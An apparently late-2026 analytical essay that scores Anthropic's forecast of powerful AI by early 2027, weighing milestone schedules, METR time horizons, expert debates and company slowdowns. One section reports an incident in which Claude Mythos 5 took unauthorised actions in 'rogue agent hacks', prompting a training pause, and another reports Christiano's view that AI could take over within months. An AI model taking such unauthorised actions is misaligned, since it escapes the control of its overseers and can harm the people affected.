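AI models learn from data far less efficiently than people do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as much, and perhaps a million times.

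Larger models learn more from each token, but scaling laws imply that size alone can't close the gap. In the form used for Chinchilla, the loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of data and $E$ is the error that no model can avoid. When developers divide their compute in the best way between size and data, the parameter term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term completely, and could then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, $D'$:

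$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

So even infinite size would cut the data requirement by less than a factor of ten.

Amodei told Patel that the comparison is partly unfair, because evolution has shaped the human brain, while a model starts from random numbers. Patel objects that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a trained model. Models also still need examples from hundreds of experts to learn a new skill after pretraining, even though pretraining should have given them what evolution gave the brain.

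Amodei accepts that the puzzle is real but guesses that it doesn't matter. He is probably right about common tasks. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford very wasteful training. The problem is tasks with few examples. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell). An AI researcher told her that training a model for this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a new training programme for every small task in every laboratory.

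By Chollet's test, AI succeeds when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning, which is good evidence that a model can now learn unfamiliar rules within a session. Beating any video game sold on Steam would be a broader test, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to do this by next year. Erdil does not generally favor early dates, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

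### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun argues that text is a poor way to learn how the world behaves. He wants AI to have a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. A robot with a good world model could work out that a cup will fall if pushed too far, without having to try it. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds such systems.

A world model also has to cope with surprises. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model from a team including LeCun that adjusts while planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence and argues that agents must keep learning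 from experience because the world is too complex for any simulator.

The main reply is that general-purpose models are getting better at physical control without a separate world model. Claude Fable 5.2's results with simulated robot arms are an example. A more convincing test would have a robot do unfamiliar chores in many homes that nobody had prepared for it. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, which would be progress on only one chore.

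Even if LeCun is right about household robots, Anthropic's date might not change much. The company's definition requires AI to operate equipment through digital connections, and many instruments are far more predictable than a kitchen. His objection would matter more if discoveries in biology or engineering required physical intuition that models can't get from text and data.

### Original insight

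Of the abilities AI may still lack, original insight is the most directly relevant to Nobel-level intellect. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on this. Ord accepts that AI systems are starting to automate proof but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields.

Wiblin describes how OpenAI's model answered Paul Erdős's question about dots on a sheet. It listed possible approaches, worked through them until one was left, and persisted with it. It also used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. A human mathematician had started on the same approach but gave up because it was so laborious. Wiblin would be more impressed if a model suddenly saw a problem in a completely new way, because training doesn't directly reward that.

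This standard may be too demanding, since people also make most discoveries by applying familiar tools to new problems. The later proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a completely new construction, which also makes it harder to argue that AI only recombines known ideas. Better evidence of insight would be scientists choosing to work on questions that AI posed.

Patel replies to Ord that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. He also thinks this gap matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts while AI companies want any recipe that makes a model better. The researcher Sholto Douglas told him that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have been invented two years earlier. If much of AI research consists of combining known ideas and testing them patiently, AI could speed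 it up enormously without having any profound ideas.

### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models make unpredictable mistakes because they predict text instead of reasoning from explicit facts and rules. He doubts that scaling will fix these mistakes and favours combining neural networks with older, rule-based methods.

Andrej Karpathy expects slow progress rather than a permanent barrier. *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* quotes him describing a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He recalls that Tesla's self-driving project got through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

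METR's success curve gives a similar figure for AI agents. For tasks much shorter than the time horizon $h$, the chance of failure on a task of length $t$ is about $(t/h)^{\beta}$. Cutting failures tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, requires the horizon to grow by a factor of $10^{1/\beta}$. With the slope METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 ($\beta \approx 0.6$), that factor is 46, or 5.5 doublings, which would take 22 months at four months per doubling. With the steeper slope from METR's check, it would take a little over a year.

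AI's success rate on a task it completes 90% of the time today would then reach 99.9% between early 2029 and the summer of 2030. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks would be years to decades at 50% success but only hours or days at 90%.

If Marcus is right, the failure rate should eventually stop falling, even on short tasks that models have had ample opportunity to learn. If Karpathy is right, it should keep falling by a factor of ten at regular intervals. To tell the difference, researchers would need tests with almost no broken tasks, since even a few would make the failure rate appear to level off.

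### How far training on checkable tasks carries over

Several of these disputes depend on whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also improves performance on tasks that nobody can check. If it teaches general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, more of this training could provide much of what sceptics think is missing. If it mostly teaches separate skills, companies will have to train each one, which they can't do for many jobs.

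Besides an automatic check, such training requires the model to make thousands of attempts from the same starting point. Dwarkesh Podcast gives the example of online shopping. Checking automatically whether an order went through is easy, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that were practising on its checkout page. Developers can build a copy of the website for practice, but they can't faithfully copy an election, a court case or a new business, where the result may also take months or years to arrive.

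Amodei expects broad training to overcome this, as it did in pretraining. He told Patel that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalised poorly, while GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, generalised much better. He sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He also said that Anthropic already sees substantial improvement on tasks that can't be checked, though his small remaining doubt about the ten-year forecast is about those tasks.

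Patel sees signs that the effect is weak. Companies pay to train models on individual office programs, which should be unnecessary if a model could learn them while working. Amodei also explained that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, so a longer version of a familiar task may need its own training. But neither is strong evidence. A company would pay to make its model good at Excel today even if it expected a better general learner next year.

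As a rough calculation, suppose AI can now complete one-hour messy tasks half the time, and its horizon on checkable tasks doubles every four months. If its horizon on messy tasks grows at the same rate, it will reach one working month in about May 2029. At half that rate, it will get there in November 2031, and at a quarter, in October 2036. Different assumptions about how much slower AI improves on messy tasks could explain much of the disagreement between early and late forecasters.

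An AI company could measure how well training on checkable tasks carries over to work such as planning research or managing a project. It would train otherwise identical models on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of checkable task, then have people grade each model's work without knowing which model did it. Wiblin suspects companies may already know the answer from their own experiments, but he has seen nothing published.

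### Could automated research fill the gaps?

Some forecasters accept that AI still lacks important abilities but expect powerful AI soon anyway, because they think automated AI researchers will work out how to add them. In December 2025, Patel called this "super implausible". He couldn't see how an AI without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century.

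By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, though gaps in its abilities remained. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". AI's progress in mathematics had changed his mind by convincing him that AI could do AI research without the abilities it lacked. Researchers can measure progress in AI research, for example, by a model's loss on unseen text or by how quickly it masters a new video game.

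The critic Cindy Wu objected that choosing measures a model can't game is most of the work. AI's poor results on tests of research judgement support her. Patel replied that improvements in training data have come mainly from better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. That makes his route plausible but doesn't show that AI will choose the right experiments. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

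### What Karpathy's reversal shows

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that AI agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. He said they were not intelligent enough and lacked the ability to handle more than text, use a computer or learn continually (Fortune, 2025). Two months later he tried new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

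None of the named gaps had closed. As Wiblin explains it, more training had made mistakes rare enough for agents to be useful. In programming, agents could work around what they lacked because the code served as their memory and tests caught many of their mistakes. A list of real weaknesses can therefore be a poor guide to when AI becomes useful.

But Karpathy's original forecast was about more than programming. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, points out that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. His December remarks were about coding tools, and no model yet meets the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. His ten-year forecast for that kind of agent could still be right. His reversal is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a particular gap will block progress for ten years, but it is only one case, in the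 field where AI companies had worked hardest and results are easiest to check.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations had to change how they worked. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them, and they expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

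Most of these objections are only about the effects of powerful AI, not when it will arrive. A system could meet every part of Anthropic's definition in 2027, and hospitals could still take until the 2040s to reorganise around it.

One part of their argument does concern the date. They think developers can't learn everything that matters from benchmarks and simulations, so AI needs experience in real use to improve. If caution slows adoption, AI will get less of that experience and its abilities will grow more slowly. This is close to Patel's point about elections and court cases, and it depends on the same open question about how far training carries over. They also doubt that crossing any single AGI threshold would bring sudden change, which is a reason to care less about the date but not to expect a later one.

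Amodei agrees that adoption takes time. He told Patel that large companies adopt Claude Code months later than start-ups do because they need legal approval, security checks and a plan for thousands of staff, although they still adopt it faster than they usually adopt new technology. Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope". He argues that skilled immigrants find useful work quickly, and that a truly capable AI should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. He therefore sees slow adoption as evidence that the ability is missing.

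The best way to separate the two explanations is to look at people who want to use AI and need nobody's permission. If they still hire humans for a task, the AI probably can't do it well enough. Patel, for example, had spent over 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast by June 2025, and he still employed people to do the work.

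## Scoring the prediction for late 2026 or early 2027

Nobody can give Anthropic's forecast a final score until its window closes. But unless powerful AI came from a sudden breakthrough, visible signs would appear in 2026 before its arrival in March 2027, and observers can check whether they appear on time. Anthropic published almost none of these signs, so Greenblatt worked some out in the November 2025 post for Redwood Research that also proposed his tests of arrival.

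### A schedule for March 2027

Greenblatt started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which something like powerful AI arrives in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 had reached the level the scenario gives for June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI, but only 17 months remained before March 2027, so every step had to take about 60% as long. He meant this timeline as a middle case for someone who shares Anthropic's view, so powerful AI could still arrive on time if some milestones came a little late.

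His own forecast was three to four times slower. He expected AI in December 2026 to be where the schedule had put it in March 2026, making engineers about 1.75 times as fast and usually completing tasks that take a person nearly a day.

The speed-ups are hard to check. A speed-up of three means AI is as useful to the company as having its engineers do all their engineering work, including meetings, three times as fast. Nobody can observe that directly, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Staff surveys are weak evidence. In the early Anthropic survey that METR criticised, for example, the company counted one missing answer as a "no".

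The amount of code is a slightly better guide. Kwa reports that Anthropic's staff merged 5.8 times as much code per person in the first quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and eight times as much in the second quarter. The square-root model from the section on AI research converts these increases into speed-ups of 2.4 and 2.8. But AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. METR's 2025 trial suggests, very roughly, 1.8 times as many, which would lower the speed-ups to 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter is about 2.5. These speed-ups are for researchers, and engineers probably gain more because they spend more of their time coding.

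For September, one can work backwards from the pace of progress, as Cotra does. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's assessment that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress, algorithms must be improving $x$ times as fast, where

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 2.4$$

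Kwa quotes a formula of Greenblatt's in which algorithmic progress grows with the 0.55 power of labour. By that formula, a 2.4-fold increase in algorithmic progress would require researchers to work about 4.9 times as fast ($2.4^{1/0.55}$), which is almost exactly the September milestone.

That match is less impressive than it looks. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to give them more computers. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would then have raised it to at most 1.5 times its earlier level, which requires researchers to be about 3.5 times as fast. Across METR's full range for the pace, researchers would have to be anywhere from two to 14 times as fast.

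Task lengths are easier to compare. Greenblatt halves METR's time horizons to apply them to work inside AI companies. Doing the same here gives six hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and about 20 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September. His expected task lengths in the table are interpolated between 1.5 hours in October 2025 and eight hours at the end of 2026.

| Due | Needed for powerful AI in March 2027 | Greenblatt's own forecast | Observed | Verdict |
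|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast | Below 1.75 | 1.8 to 2.4 | Met, probably |
| March 2026 | AI completes most day-long tasks | About 3 hours | About 6 hours, with a wide margin of error | Unmeasurable |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast | Below 1.75 | 2.1 to 2.8 | Unmeasurable |
| June 2026 | AI completes most two-week tasks | About 4 hours | Under 20 hours | Missed |
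| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast | Below 1.75 | 2 to 14 | Unmeasurable |
| September 2026 | AI completes most tasks of many months | About 6 hours | About 20 hours | Missed |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually writes huge, easily checked programs from scratch | After 2026 | Months of such work by March | Met, probably |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | 1.75 times as fast, nearly day-long tasks | Agents still fail many tasks of a few hours | Missed so far |

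Greenblatt's example for October or November was rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust without losing performance. A compiler turns code into something a computer can run. No one has published a test of exactly that task, but his April 2026 post for Redwood Research mentions a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. In his own trials, AI did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code was poor.

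His example for June shows the opposite. He expected that by then AI would usually succeed at writing efficient, production-ready software to run a large model on an unfamiliar chip. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only a quarter of their coding tasks for that general kind of software. Those tasks may not be exactly as hard as his example, but they should have been easy for AI if it were on schedule.

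Unreleased models probably don't explain the shortfall in task length. A model four months ahead of the public ones would have one extra doubling, which would raise its task length from 20 hours to 40. That is still far below the 670 hours or so in four months of full-time work.

Progress has therefore been faster than Greenblatt forecast but slower than the schedule required. To stay on schedule, task length had to double nearly nine times from October 2025 to September 2026. Greenblatt expected about two doublings, and there were about 3.7, roughly a quarter of the way from his forecast to the schedule. He also expected AI companies' revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure eight months early.

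Greenblatt had said in advance that after this outcome he would move his own dates earlier, and that Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

The speed-ups kept closer to the schedule than the task lengths did, probably because engineers can discard bad work. An engineer who runs ten agents at once and keeps only the good results can gain a lot even if half the agents fail. This speeds up AI research, but Anthropic's definition requires AI that can work alone for weeks.

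### How much the milestones should change the odds

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. METR's trend pointed to a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. He thought powerful AI so soon would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough, and breakthroughs large enough to exceed the trend seemed to come about once a decade. Even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50%, because AI might take another one to four years to acquire the remaining skills. In reaching 6%, he had already given some weight to the views of people who expected it sooner, including Amodei.

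He also stated what would change his mind. If AI was making engineers about three times as fast in June 2026, and usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would raise the 6% to perhaps 15%. To see how strong he thought that evidence would be, convert both probabilities into odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\frac{0.06}{0.94} \approx 0.064, \qquad \frac{0.15}{0.85} \approx 0.176, \qquad \frac{0.176}{0.064} \approx 2.8$$

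If AI met the June milestones, the evidence would favour Anthropic's forecast by about 2.8 to 1. This means AI would be about 2.8 times as likely to meet them if powerful AI was coming by early 2027 as if it wasn't.

This ratio is surprisingly low. Suppose Greenblatt gave the June milestones a 10% chance. (He gave 15% to engineers being more than ten times as fast by December, so this is roughly in line.) For the 6% to rise to 15%, the milestones must have only a 25% chance even if powerful AI is about to arrive:

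$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.10}{0.06} = 0.25$$

But he designed the schedule as a middle case for that situation, which suggests a chance nearer 50%. At 50%, the 6% should rise to 30%. He may have thought that a breakthrough late in 2026 was the most likely route to powerful AI by March, in which case there would be little sign of it in June. Or the numbers may be rough, since he describes similar guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable".

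On the same assumptions, missing the milestones should have lowered Greenblatt's estimate only from 6% to 5%. Someone else might have started at 50% and thought AI had an even chance of meeting the milestones if powerful AI was on its way. That person's estimate should have fallen further, to about 35%.

In June, the speed-up was close to what he asked for, but the task lengths were far short, so his 15% doesn't apply. Since then, the lack of time has become the stronger argument against the prediction. His schedule allows three and a half months between automating research engineering and reaching powerful AI. To meet his cut-off of July 1, 2027, AI would have to automate research engineering by the middle of March, or by the middle of January if "early 2027" is read more strictly as ending in April.

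Greenblatt takes Anthropic's "we expect" to mean a probability of about 50% that powerful AI arrives in time, while his own forecast is 6%. If it does not arrive in time, the result will favour Greenblatt by 1.9 to 1 (94% against 50%). If it does, the result will favour Anthropic by more than 8 to 1 (50% against 6%).

### Revisions during 2026

In April 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His odds rose by a factor of about 2.3, nearly as much as the June milestones would have moved his other forecast. But this forecast is for a different event with a deadline nearly two years later, so it does not imply a 30% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

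Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He was most wrong about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected AI's time horizon on them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about 20 times as long. He also expected companies to use much more training compute in 2026. However, he found that AI's judgement was still poor and improving more slowly than its other abilities.

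METR's assessment of Anthropic in November then surprised many forecasters, including Greenblatt, who had expected a smaller acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had updated their model less than three months earlier, and even the version with the earliest dates gave less than a 4% chance of an AI speed-up this large by November. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

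When Lifland and colleagues keep only the model runs that match November's speed-up, the median date for the automated researcher is February 2027. Greenblatt's schedule has AI fully automating AI research in the same month. The median is later when they also require the runs to match May's much smaller speed-up. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. So the evidence that changed their views makes arrival sometime in 2027 look much more likely, but it supports arrival in the first few months less strongly.

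Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports other revisions in the same direction. For example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also reports many sceptics. The revisions are a weak form of agreement because most of them respond to the same heavily redacted METR report.

### The prediction about 90% of code

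One of Amodei's predictions had earlier deadlines. In March 2025, in a remark that Redwood Research quotes, he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months (by September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months (by March 2026).

The first deadline passed without it coming true, as Greenblatt concluded in November 2025, although AI was by then probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed. In May 2026 the share at Anthropic was above 80%. Amodei wrote in June that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, and by July Kwa could describe almost all of Anthropic's code as AI-written. Anthropic has not published the date on which it passed 90%, but it was probably in the first half of 2026 or shortly afterwards. The prediction therefore came true at Anthropic up to ten months late. Amodei had said "the code" without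 naming a company, and for software in general there is no good evidence that it has come true even now. (The part about essentially all code was only a "may", so it is hard to call wrong.)

Amodei's prediction was due to come true within six months but took up to 16. If powerful AI were delayed in the same proportion, it would take more than five years instead of the two Anthropic forecast, and would arrive in mid-2030. One late prediction is far too little evidence to justify adjusting the forecast this way, but it is a reason to expect Amodei's other dates to be too early as well.

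The share of code written by AI was also a poor thing to predict, because it doesn't measure how much AI helps. Suppose a company now produces eight times as much code as before and AI writes 90% of it. People write the other 10%, which is 80% of what they used to write, so AI has replaced very little of their work even though it has added a lot of code. If total output had stayed the same, a 90% share would mean that people were writing only a tenth as much code as before.

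The added code may also be worth little. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. In autumn 2025, when AI was already writing a large share of Anthropic's code, employees reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster. A better prediction would have included the company's name and an estimate of how much longer the same work would take without AI.

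### When the forecaster slows down

Anthropic is now deliberately slowing some of its own work, so it can affect whether its forecast comes true. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in the summer, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already announced a similar pause.

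In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries then coordinate limits on the rate of progress and try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

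He went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he still rejects stopping AI development but argues for slowing down enough to "navigate it safely". Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will not begin until at least January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

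*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. He has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build models.

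With a window this short, a six-week delay can decide whether a forecast comes true. Suppose the next model qualifies as powerful AI and takes four months from the start of pretraining to be ready. If training had begun on December 1, the model would have been ready around April 1, inside Anthropic's window. With a mid-January start, it will be ready in mid-May, after Anthropic's window closes at the end of April but before Greenblatt's later cut-off.

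The 14-day wait matters less for now. There is time for perhaps two more generations of models before July, so it would add about four weeks in total. It would matter more if AI made the generations much shorter, because 14 days adds 8% to a six-month generation but almost half to a one-month generation. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast its research became.

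A judge should therefore keep two records. The first is whether powerful AI arrived in the window. Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to emerge and made no exception for slowing down, so if they don't, the forecast was wrong as stated. This is the record that matters to people who planned around the date, because they needed Anthropic to allow for politics, accidents and its own caution as well as the technology.

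The second is whether powerful AI would have arrived if nobody had slowed down, which is a better test of Anthropic's technical judgement. The judge should decide now how much delay to allow for, so that the allowance can't be used to excuse any miss. Six weeks for the postponed run, about four for the summer pause and four for two waiting periods add up to about 14 weeks, which would move the July cut-off to early October 2027. Moving staff off the model-building teams may add to the delay, but nobody outside Anthropic can estimate by how much. METR's embedded evaluators could help by comparing the unreleased models with the company's internal forecasts.

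The allowance should also depend on whether other companies slowed down. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge, but did not say that Anthropic would build it. If Google or another leading developer does not slow down and still has no such system in July, Anthropic's own delay is a weak excuse. A slowdown that governments imposed on the whole industry would be a much stronger one.

Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by stating their assumptions. Lifland and colleagues say that their dates for an automated researcher assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A probability that assumes no slowdown has to be lowered before it can be compared with one that allows for one. If someone gives powerful AI a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date assuming no slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

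### What to look for by July 2027

These observations apply to the firmer forecast in Anthropic's blog post. A miss in July would be evidence against the weaker forecast in the company's submission to the government, but would not refute it. Another famous proof, higher revenue or a larger share of AI-written code should count for little, because all of these could happen while AI still can't work alone for weeks.

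Together, the following would confirm the forecast:

- By about the middle of March, AI does virtually all research engineering at a leading company, and outside evaluators with access to internal data agree.
- AI then carries on that company's research for at least a month without human help, and progress doesn't slow.
- Agents complete at least 80% of a varied set of tasks that take a skilled person several weeks, including tasks that people have to judge.
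- In biology, hypotheses that AI records before the experiments turn out to be right at least as often as those of leading biologists, and engineers rate its complete designs as highly as the best human work.
- AI runs an unfamiliar automated laboratory for a month, and people rarely have to step in.

Any of these would count heavily against it:

- In spring 2027, OpenAI's agents still fail a third or more of the tasks that take a person half a day.
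- People still have to steer or contribute to most code changes at Google DeepMind.
- Google's newest model still falls short of the company's own thresholds for automating AI research. The forecasting site FutureSearch notes that Gemini 4 Argon had not reached them, and gives about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing one before the end of 2027.
- The best models still do little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.
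- On July 1, no company has a system that meets all four parts of Anthropic's definition, and that includes companies that never slowed down.
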